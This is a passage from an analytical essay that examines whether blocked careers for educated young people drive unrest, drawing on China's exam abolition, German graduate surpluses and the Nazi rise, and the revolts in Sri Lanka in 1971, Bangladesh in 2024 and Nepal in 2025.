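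Suppose a man would have a 4% chance of elite status after a successful revolution. Under the exam, his chance is 3% in a high-quota prefecture and 1% in a low-quota one. If abolition cuts both to 0.5%, his gain from revolution rises from 1 to 3.5 percentage points in the high-quota prefecture, but only from 3 to 3.5 in the low-quota one. Abolition therefore increases the incentive to rebel most in prefectures where the exam had offered the best chances.

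The model also predicts a stronger response where people can organise more easily. Consistent with this, Bai and Jia found that quotas had a smaller effect in prefectures divided between several dialects. They did not try to distinguish calculation from frustration as motives, so the result fits relative deprivation about as well as it fits opportunity cost.

The tests leave a weakness in the argument that the revolutionaries were disappointed commoners. The quotas cannot show whether they were candidates who had failed or junior gentry who could no longer advance, because a higher quota meant more hopeful candidates but also more men who already held the lowest degree. A 24-year-old who had just passed and hoped to climb further also lost his prospects, and the 1906 regulations gave him nothing. Counting the men who reached the top of the system provides little evidence about men like him.

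### What is known about the revolutionaries themselves

Bai and Jia had no systematic information on the revolutionaries' families or schooling, so their data don't show how many had prepared for the exam. The median age in the Revolutionary Alliance was 24, the age at which men typically entered the gentry. They found biographies for 63 of the Alliance's 106 leading members. Of the 32 with only a traditional education, 12 had joined a revolutionary group before 1905 and 20 after. Of the 31 with some modern education, 17 had joined before and 14 after. This is the closest the evidence comes to showing individual aspirants becoming rebels, and Bai and Jia warn against relying on it.

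Hu Hanmin, a revolutionary who later helped to lead the Nationalist Party, asked, "who would have followed the revolution if the exam were not abolished?" Jia is almost as direct in *Did the End of China's Examination System Spur Its Revolution?*, writing that the loss of the exam instigated people to rebel. The article's abstract more carefully calls this the interpretation most consistent with the data. The careful wording is better because inferring the motives of 1,277 people from the quotas of their home prefectures risks the ecological fallacy.

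Even if all of those 1,277 had been exam candidates, they would have made up fewer than one in a thousand of the men who registered for a typical round. Others found different careers. *Introduction to Bai (2017)*, a seminar handout by 張 (2017), summarises a later study in which Bai used the same quotas. After the abolition, a quota per head one standard deviation higher was associated with about 0.23 more modern factories a year and 0.66 more students leaving for Japan. The Alliance began among Chinese exiles and students in Tokyo, so some young men may have become revolutionaries only after a blocked career sent them abroad. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the effect of quotas barely changed when Bai and Jia allowed for the number of students in Japan.

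Introducing an exam seems to have the opposite effect on attitudes. *Meritocracy as Authoritarian Cooptation* argues that the entrance exam China introduced for government jobs around 2000 strengthened ordinary people's belief that they could rise, although few candidates pass. Chinese graduates today face a different problem, a shortage of the jobs they trained for.

### Protests against the gentry

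The abolition may also have caused unrest among people who had never hoped to pass. According to *The Making of Bad Gentry* (Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2022), degree holders in the local elite collected extra taxes to pay for public goods. The state supervised them, and a man who stole the money could lose his chance of promotion. Abolishing the exam removed this penalty. Hao and colleagues found that prefectures where the exam had offered better prospects had more protests against local elites after the abolition.

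In this account, villagers protested against the gentry whose careers had been blocked because of how the gentry treated them, and the exam itself may not have mattered to the villagers. Hao and colleagues used the protests as a stand-in for bad local government, so their evidence that the gentry became more corrupt is indirect. Villagers might also have protested more because taxes rose to pay for reforms, or because the gentry had lost the prestige that came with the exam.

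Both mechanisms can operate together, since one concerns ambitious young men who joined underground groups and the other concerns taxpayers. Disappointed ambition better explains the membership figures, because recruits from high-quota places joined the Alliance within months of the edict, too soon for local government to have deteriorated much. By 1911 there had been six years for gentry rule to worsen, so an uprising in a high-quota prefecture could have drawn on either grievance. Bai and Jia tested whether the gentry's role in providing public goods explained their results, but they judged its importance by how often a place had droughts and floods, which is a crude measure of the quality of local government.

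## Germany's graduate surpluses, 1820s–1933

Unlike China, which closed its main career ladder by edict, Germany always kept open the route from university into the professions, but four times between 1780 and 1933 it had many more qualified people than posts. Titze (1982) dated these surpluses in *Enrollment Expansion and Academic Overcrowding in Germany*, using a very large collection of university statistics and concentrating on Prussia, the largest German state.

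| Surplus | Overcrowded professions | People affected | Upheaval that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 to just after 1800 | Protestant clergy, higher government service | Not yet thousands | None inside Prussia |
| Mid-1820s to 1840s | Protestant clergy, law, some secondary teaching | Not yet thousands | Revolution of 1848 |
| 1880s and 1890s | Almost all | Thousands | None |
| 1920s and early 1930s | Almost all | Tens of thousands | Nazi takeover, 1933 |

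Graduate surpluses coincided only loosely with upheaval. Two of the four surpluses passed without a revolution, and the revolution of November 1918 followed two decades of mostly rapid growth in professional posts.

### How a shortage produces the next surplus

University study led mainly to the church, law and government service, medicine, and secondary teaching. The state and the churches controlled most of the posts, and training took years. Suppose a church needs 100 new pastors a year and a shortage has left 150 posts empty. Anyone who qualifies gets a post at once, so more students choose theology, and eventually 150 qualify each year. After three years they have filled the empty posts. But if the course takes three years, three more groups of 150 are already studying, and 50 people from each will find no post. School-leavers then avoid theology, and the next shortage begins.

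Titze found that students from poorer families reacted most strongly to news about jobs, presumably because they needed to earn soon after their exams. When secondary teaching was overcrowded, around 1890, only 13% of elementary schoolteachers' sons at Prussian universities were taking the two main courses that led to it. By 1911–12, when prospects had improved, 57% were. Throughout the period, between two-thirds and three-quarters of the sons of higher officials and lawyers chose law or medicine, whatever the job market.

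A surplus pushes out the poorer students first. While the Protestant church was overcrowded, the share of theology students who were sons of officials or pastors rose from 55% to 72%, and the share from farming and small-business families fell from 39% to 20%. Many of those shut out never become jobless graduates, because they choose something else at 19. Those who carry on are more likely to have parents who can support them while they wait for a post.

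Governments made the swings between surplus and shortage larger. Prussia restricted access to university in response to the surplus of the 1820s, and the number of school-leavers qualified to study fell from over 15,200 in that decade to under 12,000 in the 1840s. Titze thinks the restrictions helped cause the shortages of the early 1870s. Protestant theology then had at least a third fewer students than the church needed to replace its clergy, and schools were hiring teachers who had not yet passed their exams. The number of people passing the secondary teaching exam rose from 1,066 in the 1850s to 3,967 in the 1870s, and by 1882–83 there were signs of a teacher surplus.

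The cycles varied more in length than in sequence. In Titze's figures for law at Prussian universities, they lengthened from 17 years to 26 and then 29, although he suggests that cycles became shorter after about 1850.

### The "excess of educated men" and 1848

The historian Lenore O'Boyle argued in 1970 that western Europe had an "excess of educated men" in the first half of the nineteenth century. In her account, Germany and France educated more men than they could place in suitable posts, while the problem was smaller in Britain, where business offered more openings. Men who missed out often took insecure work such as journalism, and their discontent contributed to the opposition movements behind the revolutions of 1848. This is close to what Turchin later called elite overproduction.

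Titze's dates are a problem for O'Boyle's argument. The surplus of lawyers was over by the mid-1830s, and the number of new students had been falling for years by 1848. Only the clergy still had a serious surplus in the 1840s. The argument could still hold, since a man who qualified in 1830 and never got the post he expected would have been in his forties during the revolution, and possibly just as bitter. But it would then be about middle-aged men, who are harder to find in the records than students.

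Some economic historians object that a slow accumulation of disappointed graduates cannot explain why revolutions broke out in so many places within weeks of each other. The food shortages of 1845 to 1847, which caused hunger riots across the continent, fit the timing much better. They also fit the evidence on who fought, since most of those killed on the Berlin barricades in March 1848 were journeymen and labourers. The national parliament that met in Frankfurt that May was full of university men, but a great many were judges, officials and professors who already had good posts.

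Blocked graduates may still have mattered as writers and organisers, roughly the role O'Boyle gave them. They could have shaped the revolution's demands without causing it.

### The quiet surplus of the 1880s and 1890s

The next surplus was larger and affected more professions. Public alarm peaked in 1889 and 1890, when law, medicine, secondary teaching and the Protestant church all seemed full. In response, Bismarck's government had already raised school and university fees and cut scholarships and free meals to keep poorer students out. Some of the alarm was exaggerated. The economist Wilhelm Lexis, who had calculated how many students Prussia needed, gradually withdrew his claim that it had too many doctors.

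Even so, thousands were stuck, but they did not revolt. One likely reason is that the professions filled up at different times, so students could move between them. As law became overcrowded in the late 1870s, many turned to medicine, and when teaching also filled up in the early 1880s, more chose theology. The share of students leaving Protestant theology for another subject rose from 7% in 1887–88 to 16% in 1899–1900. The Catholic priesthood was short of men throughout, and the number of school-leavers intending to enter it quadrupled.

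Most of those who had already qualified as teachers had to wait for a permanent post. Prussia kept its schools running with trainee teachers, many of whom went unpaid for years. It added only 702 permanent teaching posts in the twelve years after 1882–83, then 3,724 in the fourteen years to 1913–14. A man who qualified in 1889 could have spent his twenties without a permanent post and still had one by forty. He also had a reason to behave while he waited, since the state would eventually appoint him.

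Some students turned to politics in these years, mainly to campaign against Jews in universities and public life. They founded nationalist associations for this purpose in 1881. Overcrowding may have helped these associations recruit, but it can't fully explain them, because they started several years before the surplus peaked.

In the 1930s, graduates lacked several of the outlets that had eased earlier surpluses. The Depression closed almost every profession at once, business offered few alternatives, and the state was cutting its spending. A stable monarchy had also given way to the Weimar Republic, a young democracy that many educated Germans had never accepted. These conditions are at least as plausible an explanation for the different outcomes as the size of the surplus.

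### Weimar's students

Enrolment was 87,348 in the winter of 1925–26 and reached 134,767 in the summer of 1931, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Enrollment in Academic Institutions of Higher Education (1914-1943/44)*. On the eve of the First World War it had been 79,511. Women accounted for more than a quarter of the increase after 1925. Enrolment grew partly because many students put off graduating when they saw how few jobs there were. Titze puts the number of surplus graduates in the tens of thousands, which would not include anyone who stayed at university to avoid unemployment.

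The Nazi student league succeeded much earlier than the party did. It won a majority on the student council at Erlangen in 1929, the year after the party took less than 3% of the vote in a national election. In July 1931, eighteen months before Hitler became chancellor, the league took over leadership of the national student federation.

This is the best evidence that the graduate surplus helped the Nazis, but it is ambiguous. The voters were students, and most had not yet applied for a professional post. Fear of unemployment could have influenced them, but so could the nationalism they had learned at home or in student fraternities, many of which had excluded Jews for decades. A convincing test would compare subjects or universities with better and worse job prospects, which is impossible with national totals alone.

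### Who voted for the Nazis

Germany had a secret ballot, so historians know how each district voted but not how each person did. King, Rosen and colleagues (2008), in *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler*, used results from 681 districts between 1924 and 1933 to estimate how different occupations voted. Inferring individual behaviour directly from district averages risks the ecological fallacy, so they combined two kinds of information.

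1. Arithmetic sets limits. If 600 of a district's 1,000 electors voted Nazi and 500 were self-employed, at least 100 of the self-employed must have voted Nazi, because there were only 500 other people. The true share was somewhere between 20% and 100%.
2. Comparing districts narrows the range. If the Nazi vote was consistently higher where more people were self-employed, a figure towards the top of the range is more likely.

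To compare similar districts, they divided the districts into six groups by religion and unemployment and ran the calculation separately for each group. They still had to estimate thirty unknown numbers, one for each pairing of five occupational groups with six groups of parties, from eleven known totals. They acknowledge that this is impossible without assumptions.

In July 1932, 31.1% of eligible voters chose the Nazis. Support was lower among the unemployed. Those who turned against the government mostly went to the Communists, and in Protestant areas to the Social Democrats as well. Nazi support was far above the national figure among the self-employed, such as shopkeepers, craftsmen, small farmers and lawyers. In Protestant areas, it was also far higher among domestic employees and people who worked in a relative's business or on the family farm. In Catholic areas, domestic employees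 mostly stayed with the Catholic Centre Party. Support among blue-collar and white-collar workers with jobs was close to the national figure.

King and colleagues attribute this to what each party offered. The Depression hurt shopkeepers and the unemployed alike, but a shopkeeper was in little danger of losing his job. He wanted customers, cheap credit and protection for private property, which the Nazis promised and the Communists threatened. Someone without work had more to gain from welfare and less property to lose. This fits neither of the simple theories of unrest well. Opportunity cost, for example, can't explain why the unemployed leaned towards one extremist party and shopkeepers towards another.

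The direction of these results is more convincing than their size. The model estimates that more than 90% of the self-employed in Protestant areas with high unemployment voted Nazi in July 1932. That leaves less than 10% for all other parties and abstention combined, although 19% of the whole electorate abstained or voted for minor parties. The model also estimates that the self-employed in Catholic areas with high unemployment voted strongly for the Social Democrats and the Centre Party, a result King and colleagues could not explain. They used occupations from the 1933 census for every election back to 1924, so their earlier estimates are probably less reliable.

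None of this shows how jobless graduates voted. The census counted about 5.8 million unemployed people, so even 50,000 graduates would have been less than 1% of them and could all have voted Nazi without visibly changing the estimate. The study counts established lawyers and doctors as self-employed, and teachers with posts as white-collar workers. It does make it unlikely that being out of work in itself drove people to Hitler.

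### Who joined the party

Membership records describe individuals, so they avoid the problem of the secret ballot. *The Young Membership of the NSDAP between 1925 and 1933* (Falter 2013) uses a sample of 13,024 cards from Nazi Party (NSDAP) files. Recruits between 1925 and 1932 had a median age of 28, and 18% were under 21.

Few of the recruits under 21 look like blocked graduates. About 61% were workers, most of them skilled, and over half lived in places with fewer than 5,000 inhabitants. Among the men, who made up 95% of these recruits, workers were under-represented, at 62% against 68% of all men their age, although Falter emphasises that workers were over-represented overall. About 7% had no occupation, against 6% of young men generally. More may have been out of work, since an unemployed fitter would probably still have given his trade on his card. Around three-quarters of those who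 joined under the age of 21 between 1925 and 1927 resigned at least once, although a good number came back.

*Rise and Fall in the Third Reich* (Blum and de Bromhead, 2017) uses the records of almost 14,000 ordinary soldiers and non-commissioned officers. These contain information that the party cards lack, and give each man's schooling, the occupation he trained for, the one he practised and his father's. The odds of belonging to the party were nearly twice as high for sons of high-status fathers as for sons of low-status ones. Party members had also risen further above their fathers, but this was because they had trained for better occupations, usually before they joined. Once Blum and de Bromhead allowed for that early rise, members had done no better than non-members.

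This suggests that the party attracted ambitious people, but at first sight it counts against the idea that it attracted people whose careers were blocked. Members did not end up in worse jobs than other men with the same training, as they should have if they had been unusually likely to train for a profession and fail to enter it. However, the army recorded their jobs between 1936 and 1945, when Germany had plenty of work, so a man who had been stuck in 1932 might have caught up by then. The sample also leaves out officers, who were more likely to be graduates, and fewer than 300 of the men belonged to the party itself.

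The largest study of Nazi Party membership is *Hysteresis and Selection in the Rise of Fascism* (Bosshart, Deter and colleagues, 2026), which used an AI model to read images of membership cards for about 11 million people, nearly everyone who ever joined. Early members were disproportionately middle-class and overwhelmingly male, and later ones increasingly resembled the population around them. The great rush to join came after the election of March 1933, when Hitler was already in power, so most members were joining the governing party rather than protesting against a government that had failed them.

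The neighbours of early Nazi Party members were much more likely to join. About 95% of the variation in membership between municipalities was within counties, so nearby places with similar economies often had very different numbers of Nazis. This is hard to explain by regional job markets. In the rush of 1933, membership grew by about three percentage points more in municipalities that already had a member, and by almost another point where one of those members was a teacher. Teaching was one of the overcrowded professions, but the membership cards don't show whether these teachers had struggled to find posts. Bosshart and colleagues treat the pattern as descriptive, since something else could have produced both the early members and the rush. In Harvard Gazette's *Who joined the Nazi Party*, Weigand, one of the team, compared it to a riot, in which the person who throws the first stone is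 a radical but the last to join may not be.

The SS, the party's elite paramilitary force, is the part of the movement that most resembles a blocked generation. Its members were disproportionately men born between about 1905 and 1912, often with degrees or doctorates, who worked in academic, legal or medical professions. They were between 19 and 26 when university enrolment peaked in 1931, so they were looking for their first posts at the worst time. But the SS selected its recruits and wanted fit, educated young men, at least for its higher ranks. Its membership may therefore reflect its selection criteria more than who was angry. Many of these men were also already working in the professions they had trained for when they filled in their membership cards.

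Bosshart and colleagues also had an AI model sort 580 autobiographies that Nazi Party members wrote in 1934 for a prize competition run by the American sociologist Theodore Abel. National renewal appeared as a reason for joining in 63% of them, social belonging in 53%, anti-communism in 49%, economic hardship in 29% and antisemitism in 26%. The figure for economic hardship is well short of a majority, but it is probably too low, because people writing for a competition about their loyalty to a party in power had good reason to cite patriotism instead.

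### A cause or a recruiting pool?

Blocked graduates were most likely a recruiting pool for the Nazis. The party won almost 14 million votes in July 1932, and it would still have been by far the largest without the votes of jobless graduates, because its voters were mainly people whose shops, farms and savings were in trouble. The graduate surplus probably helped the Nazis capture the universities, and it may have supplied some of the educated men who later ran the SS and the police. That would matter a great deal for what the regime did, but much less for how it came to power.

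The new government blamed Jews and women for the surplus. In April 1933 it dismissed most Jewish civil servants and passed a Law against the Overcrowding of German Schools and Universities, which limited Jews to 1.5% of new students. It also tried to reduce the number of women students. By the summer of 1939, enrolment had fallen to 56,477, less than half its 1933 level. Part of the fall was due to the low birth rate during the First World War and the appeal of careers outside the universities.

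## South Asian revolts over government jobs: Sri Lanka 1971, Bangladesh 2024, Nepal 2025

Educated young people started the revolts in Sri Lanka in 1971, Bangladesh in 2024 and Nepal in 2025, whereas German graduates who could not find posts could at most join a movement that other people had built. Many observers have blamed blocked careers for all three South Asian revolts, but only the one in Bangladesh was set off by a dispute over entry to government jobs.

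### Why graduates wait for a government post

A graduate in these countries who does not work for the state may well end up without a contract, a pension or protection against dismissal. The World Bank found that 44% of Bangladesh's university graduates work in informal jobs, according to bdnews24.com's *44% of university graduates in Bangladesh work informal jobs* (2026). In Nepal, about 500,000 young people enter the labour market every year, but only a handful of business groups employ more than 10,000 people each, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Why reforming business climate is vital to keeping youths home* (2026). A civil servant, by contrast, usually has a job for life, a pension and a status that helps in finding a spouse. Bangladesh also roughly doubled its civil servants' basic pay in 2015.

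About 338,000 people applied for 3,140 posts in the Bangladeshi civil service exam that began in April 2024, or 108 for each post. Trying could still be sensible. If, for example, a private job pays 20,000 taka a month, a government post pays 40,000, and both last thirty years, the government post is worth an extra 7.2 million taka. A 5% chance of getting it is then worth 360,000 taka, or eighteen months of private pay. A graduate who thinks he has that chance might well spend eighteen months studying for the exam if his parents can support him. Egyptian and Tunisian graduates queued for state jobs in much the same way.

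Waiting of this kind helps explain why unemployment rises with education. The unemployment rate is 13.54% among highly educated Bangladeshis, with about 885,000 graduates out of work, and 1.25% among people with no schooling, according to IANS's *Bangladesh's educated youth face rising unemployment, shrinking career prospects* (2026). People with no schooling are generally poorer, and few of them can afford to go without work. The graduate rate rose only slowly before the revolt, from about 11% in 2017 to 12% in 2022.

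### Sri Lanka's insurrection

On the night of 5 April 1971, young people armed mainly with shotguns and home-made bombs attacked police stations across Ceylon, as Sri Lanka was called until 1972. They belonged to the People's Liberation Front, a Marxist movement founded by Rohana Wijeweera in the 1960s and known by its Sinhala initials, JVP. They held some rural areas for a few weeks before the army retook them. The government estimated that about 1,200 people died, while other estimates are in the many thousands.

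The JVP had supported the left-wing coalition that won the 1970 election, but by March 1971 it had turned against the new government, which declared a state of emergency and jailed Wijeweera. According to *The Insurrectionary JVP and the Sri Lankan State*, the remaining leaders decided on 2 April to attack. They probably acted then because the police were closing in, since the job market had not changed that spring.

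Contemporaries interpreted the revolt differently. In *The Ceylonese Insurrection*, Halliday (1971) saw it as a new front in a social revolution spreading across Asia. The International Labour Organisation (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, looked for its causes in the education system. Its mission, led by the British economist Dudley Seers, reported in 1971 that about one in seven people in the labour force were out of work. Most of the unemployed were young, and many had been to secondary school. Free education had expanded much faster than the number of office jobs, which pupils who passed their exams expected to get.

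The title of the mission's report, *Matching Employment Opportunities and Expectations*, sums up this diagnosis. Seers drew lessons for other countries in *New light on structural unemployment* (1972). Structural unemployment lasts because the available jobs don't match those people have prepared for, so economic growth alone may not end it.

Other economists have doubted that Sri Lanka's schools were the main problem. Martin Rama concluded in 2003 that most of the unemployed were waiting for "good" jobs, in the public sector or in protected private firms, rather than taking the "bad" ones available at once. If so, young people wanted clerical posts because those posts were better, and changing the curriculum would not have reduced the number of people waiting for them.

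### Who the suspects were

The anthropologist Gananath Obeyesekere published the best-known analysis of the insurgents in 1974, using records of 10,192 suspects. Most were Sinhalese Buddhists from the countryside in their late teens or twenties. They had typically attended Sinhala-language secondary schools, and few had been to university. Many had no job, and others were doing work they thought beneath their education. Obeyesekere explained the revolt by politics as well as economics. He argued that villagers followed politics closely, but a small elite still made the decisions, and these young people had no way into it.

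The records cover people the authorities suspected, not all of whom had fought. Some had surrendered after the government promised lenient treatment, and the police had arrested others on suspicion. The records leave out insurgents who died in the fighting. *The Insurrectionary JVP and the Sri Lankan State* describes the JVP of 1971 as a set of loose, shifting networks rather than an army with a membership roll. Most people associated with it had only a weak connection and played minor roles, so a suspect could have attacked a police station or just gone to one lecture.

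Even an accurate list of insurgents would need a comparison group. Suppose 70% of them had been to secondary school. Schooling would help explain who rebelled only if the share was different among neighbours of the same age. If it was 40%, schooling would look important, but the gap could also arise because the police were quicker to arrest educated youths. Nobody has good enough figures on the neighbours to settle this. The suspects probably had more schooling than the average young villager, but they were also much like hundreds of thousands of others who stayed at home. Roughly half a million people were unemployed, so even if every suspect had been jobless, they would have made up about one in fifty of the unemployed.

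The strongest evidence against a purely economic explanation is that young Tamils, the largest minority, hardly took part in the 1971 revolt. They wanted government posts at least as much as young Sinhalese did, and the state had been shutting them out since it made Sinhala the only official language in 1956. In 1971 it also began requiring higher marks from Tamil-language applicants to university. But the JVP recruited among the Sinhalese, and one of its standard lectures for recruits presented Tamil plantation workers as instruments of Indian expansion. Some young Tamils later took up arms for a separate state. Both groups had similar grievances about work and education, but they blamed different people and rebelled at different times, depending on who was organising them.

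### Bangladesh from the court ruling to 5 August

Bangladesh began reserving government jobs for people who had fought in its 1971 war of independence, and later extended the quota to their children and grandchildren. Islam and Faisal (2026) report in *The July Revolution* that 30% of public-sector jobs were reserved for fighters' descendants and about 26% for women, particular districts, indigenous communities and disabled people, which left fewer than half for open competition. Many students also believed that the fighters' quota rewarded families loyal to the Awami League, which had led the independence movement and governed since 2009 under Sheikh Hasina. After large protests in 2018, her government abolished the quotas for the better posts.

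The events of 2024 followed in quick succession:

- **5 June:** The High Court ruled that abolishing the quotas had been unlawful.
- **1 July:** Students began street protests. They had no idea, according to The Daily Star's *A chronicle of the July Uprising*, that they were about to change the country's history.
- **14–16 July:** Hasina asked whether jobs should go to the grandchildren of Razakars, the militia that had helped Pakistan in 1971, and students took this as an insult. Her party's student wing attacked them, and on 16 July police shot dead Abu Sayed, an unarmed student, on camera.
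- **18 July:** Police fired tear gas and bullets at students on a private university campus in Dhaka. Sabur, in *This is not my Revolution*, describes local people and students from other private universities rushing to help. The government cut off the internet.
- **21 July:** The Supreme Court cut the quota for fighters' descendants to 5% and opened 93% of posts to competition.
- **3–5 August:** Organisers demanded that Hasina resign. Around a hundred people died on 4 August, and the next day she fled to India as crowds marched on her residence.

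Domestic monitors confirmed 819 deaths, according to Islam and Faisal, while the United Nations human rights office estimated as many as 1,400. The dead also included police officers whom crowds killed after the government fell.

### The job grievance and the killings

The students had won almost everything they had asked for when the Supreme Court ruled on 21 July 2024, but Hasina still fell two weeks later. In 2018, a concession on the same issue had ended the protests and left her in power. The most important difference was that security forces had killed well over a hundred people before the 2024 ruling. This comparison is the best evidence that the quotas alone would not have brought down the government, but it isn't conclusive because other things had also changed since 2018. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation points to double-digit food inflation and an election that the main opposition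 party boycotted.

The number of jobs at stake was also small. If the 30% quota had applied to the exam that began in April 2024, it would have reserved 942 of the 3,140 posts. Cutting it to 5% would have released 785 of those, or one for every 430 applicants. The quotas covered many other state jobs too, but most students who marched could not have expected to gain a post by winning. They were more likely objecting to the unfairness of the rule. This fits relative deprivation better than opportunity cost, because a quota visibly gives someone else what a candidate thinks he has earned.

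The one survey of younger protesters, Mondal (2026), *Protest Participation and Social Media Engagement of College Students*, questioned 125 pupils in the last two years of school in August and September 2024. Of these, 77.6% had protested in the streets. Their reasons for joining included the future of Bangladesh (86.4%), reform of the job quotas (77.6%) and police violence against unarmed people (72%). The odds that a pupil had marched were 2.6 times higher for each standard deviation increase in their score on a combined measure of state repression.

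This does not separate the two motives, because Mondal built the repression measure by statistically grouping answers that tended to go together, and that group included the question about job quotas. The pupils answered after the killings and the government's fall, and they passed the questionnaire from friend to friend, so keen protesters probably recruited other keen protesters.

Forty-two of the 45 pupils at English-medium schools had marched, compared with 55 of the 80 at Bengali-medium schools. English-medium pupils usually come from richer families and are presumably less likely to be counting on the civil service exam. Mondal thinks they saw more of the protests online. The sample is tiny, but together with the arrival of private-university students on 18 July, it suggests that the revolt grew by drawing in people with little personal stake in the quotas.

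Blocked access to government jobs probably explains who began the protests and why they persisted. Bangla Outlook contrasts the quota protests with the 2018 movement for safer roads, which started with strong emotions but faded under repression because few of its supporters had a material interest in continuing. University students who wanted government jobs had that interest, and they had a network from earlier quota protests. They could therefore start a movement and sustain it until the killings brought in the wider public and turned a dispute over recruitment into a revolution.

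### Nepal's uprising

Nepal's protests began after the government blocked major social media platforms on 4 September 2025 because they had not registered under its new rules. No court or ministry had recently closed a route into government jobs. Young people had been using the platforms to share pictures of politicians' children, whom they called "nepo kids", enjoying expensive clothes and holidays. Thousands demonstrated on 8 September, and police killed at least 19 people. The next day crowds burned the parliament, the Supreme Court and politicians' homes, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned. In all, 77 people died in the protests and their aftermath.

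Many accounts describe this as a revolt of the unemployed. The ILO's 2026 report on youth employment cites Nepal, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka as countries where frustration over poor job prospects can turn into unrest, according to The Kathmandu Post's *ILO links youth joblessness in Nepal to growing political frustration* (2026). But that part of the report gives no separate youth unemployment figure for Nepal.

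Poudel, Dahal and colleagues (2026), in *Nepal's Gen-Z Movement*, surveyed 865 people aged 16 to 28 between November 2025 and January 2026. Respondents could choose more than one cause of the movement, and 79% chose corruption or lack of accountability, 57% the weak economy and 45% the social media ban. In Bagmati, the province around Kathmandu where the largest protests took place, 91% chose corruption and 45% the economy. In Lumbini, in the south-west, 73% chose the economy. Across the whole survey, 73% wanted the interim government to control corruption and 47% wanted it to create jobs.

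Only 26% of the respondents had joined street protests, so most of these answers are opinions about other people's motives. Those who stayed away mostly gave practical reasons, such as lack of time, work or fear for their safety, and only 5% said they did not support the cause. This gives some support to the opportunity-cost theory, since having a job kept some sympathisers at home. Previous political activity strongly predicted taking part, although about a quarter of those who had been passive became involved.

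A study by Tribhuvan University economists for the Finance Ministry comes closer to the blocked-ladder account. New Business Age's *Study Links Gen-Z Uprising to Corruption, Unemployment and Governance Failures* reports that about 98% of participants had completed secondary school. Students, the unemployed and the self-employed were among the largest groups. According to Kantipur's *Gen-G Movement* (2026), the economists concluded that unemployed people have free time, become frustrated and therefore join rebellions. A profile of participants cannot support that conclusion because, like the records of Sri Lankan suspects, it does not show how participants differed from people of the same age who stayed at home. Many participants were also still students and had not yet looked for the jobs they supposedly could not get.

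Published figures for youth unemployment in Nepal also differ. Poudel and colleagues give a rate of 12.6%, but this looks like the rate for all ages. The 2023 Living Standards Survey found nearly a quarter of those aged 15 to 24 unemployed, almost double the overall rate, according to Deccan Herald's *Nepal's Gen Z sees little hope at home*. Nepal's statistics office has published a youth rate of 12.7% based on data for 2021–22, according to Rauniyar's (2026) *12.7% youth unemployed, over Rs 1,500 billion ‘life-cycle deficit’ in Nepal*. The survey's higher figure is probably the better guide for people in their late teens and early twenties.

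Poor job prospects were at least a background cause of Nepal's revolt, but they do not explain its timing. In the national opinion surveys that Poudel and colleagues cite, the scarcity of work was among the top concerns in 2017 and 2018, when about one person in ten named corruption as the biggest problem. By 2020 corruption led with 47%, and it still led in 2022. One possible reason is that people had come to blame corruption for their lack of prospects. In the 2025–26 survey, 21% of young people said they had needed a bribe or connections to get something done in a government office. Politicians' children became a target of anger in Nepal, much as the fighters' grandchildren had in Bangladesh. In both countries, people were angry less about the shortage of good positions than about those who seemed to get them without competing.

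### Leaving instead of protesting

Besides waiting or protesting, Nepalis can go abroad, and many do. The government issued 839,000 new and renewed permits for work abroad in 2024–25, according to The Kathmandu Post, more than the number of young people entering the labour market. The number of students seeking permission to study abroad rose from about 30,000 a year in the mid-2010s to more than 110,000 in 2022–23. Money sent home makes up roughly a quarter of the economy.

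Emigration may have kept Marienthal and the English parishes near manufacturing towns calmer, and there is weak evidence that it does the same in Nepal. One in four people Poudel and colleagues surveyed planned to leave. Of these, 13% described themselves as politically active, compared with 19% of those who planned to stay. But this may be because people less interested in politics are more willing to leave, and the revolt happened after two decades of rapidly growing emigration.

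Emigration may have intensified the backlash against the social media ban. In rural areas, 56% of young people named the ban as a cause of the movement, compared with 38% in towns. Poudel and colleagues suggest that families of migrant workers depend on these platforms to speak to relatives abroad. Many households needed the platforms because their sons and daughters could not find work at home.

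### Other "Gen Z" protests

Journalists grouped Nepal's protests with others they named after Generation Z, people born from the late 1990s to the early 2010s, but the triggers varied widely. Indonesians rioted after politicians awarded themselves new perks, and power and water shortages in Madagascar led to protests and then a military coup, according to GlobalMarkets' *Street fury a portent of global unrest if economies cannot generate jobs*. Kenya's 2024 protests began over tax increases. Sri Lanka's in 2022, which drove out its president, followed an economic collapse that left people without fuel and medicine.

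GlobalMarkets identifies the shortage of stable, well-paid work as the most likely common cause. It quotes the World Bank's president, who expects 1.2 billion young people to enter the workforce in developing countries within a decade and only 400 million jobs to be created. That shortage affects dozens of countries, most of which had no uprising, so it cannot explain why these particular governments fell. Protesters also borrowed symbols and tactics from one another, which could produce a wave of protests even if their grievances had little in common.

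### Jobs and politics since the revolts

An interim government under the economist Muhammad Yunus ran Bangladesh until the election of February 2026. In November 2025, a court sentenced Hasina to death in her absence for crimes against humanity. The Bangladesh Nationalist Party won the election easily, and the protest leaders' party took only a few seats.

The job market has improved much less than the protesters hoped. BSS's *Govt aims to build Bangladesh free of educated unemployment* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the youth minister promised to end unemployment among educated people. In November the newspaper Manab Zamin (2026) described Adib Hasan, who has a master's degree in Islamic history and had been looking for work for about three years. He said he could neither pull a rickshaw nor get a job. Ending the quotas made the competition fairer but added no posts, so a candidate like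 him still faces roughly the same odds.

Nepal's traditional parties did badly in the election of 5 March 2026, and Balendra Shah, a rapper and former mayor of Kathmandu, became prime minister with a strong mandate. By July a youth group called Gen-Z Nepal was complaining that his budget did too little for young people's jobs and incomes, according to the Indian newspaper Deshbandhu (2026). That month the government also announced that it would cut about 1,800 civil service posts (The Kathmandu Post, *Government to cut around 1,800 civil service posts in bureaucracy overhaul*, 2026). Some are senior positions, so recruitment may not fall by as much, but the cuts make the state a less promising employer for graduates.

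The Kathmandu Post's *The Balendra Shah government has a strong mandate* (2026), an opinion article from December, criticises forced evictions and government by ordinance, and warns that public trust could erode. The government has drafted a plan to create 2.5 million jobs in Nepal in ten years, according to the news site Online Khabar (2026). That is 250,000 jobs a year, about half the number of young people who enter the labour market each year.

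## Tunisia and Egypt, 2010–2011

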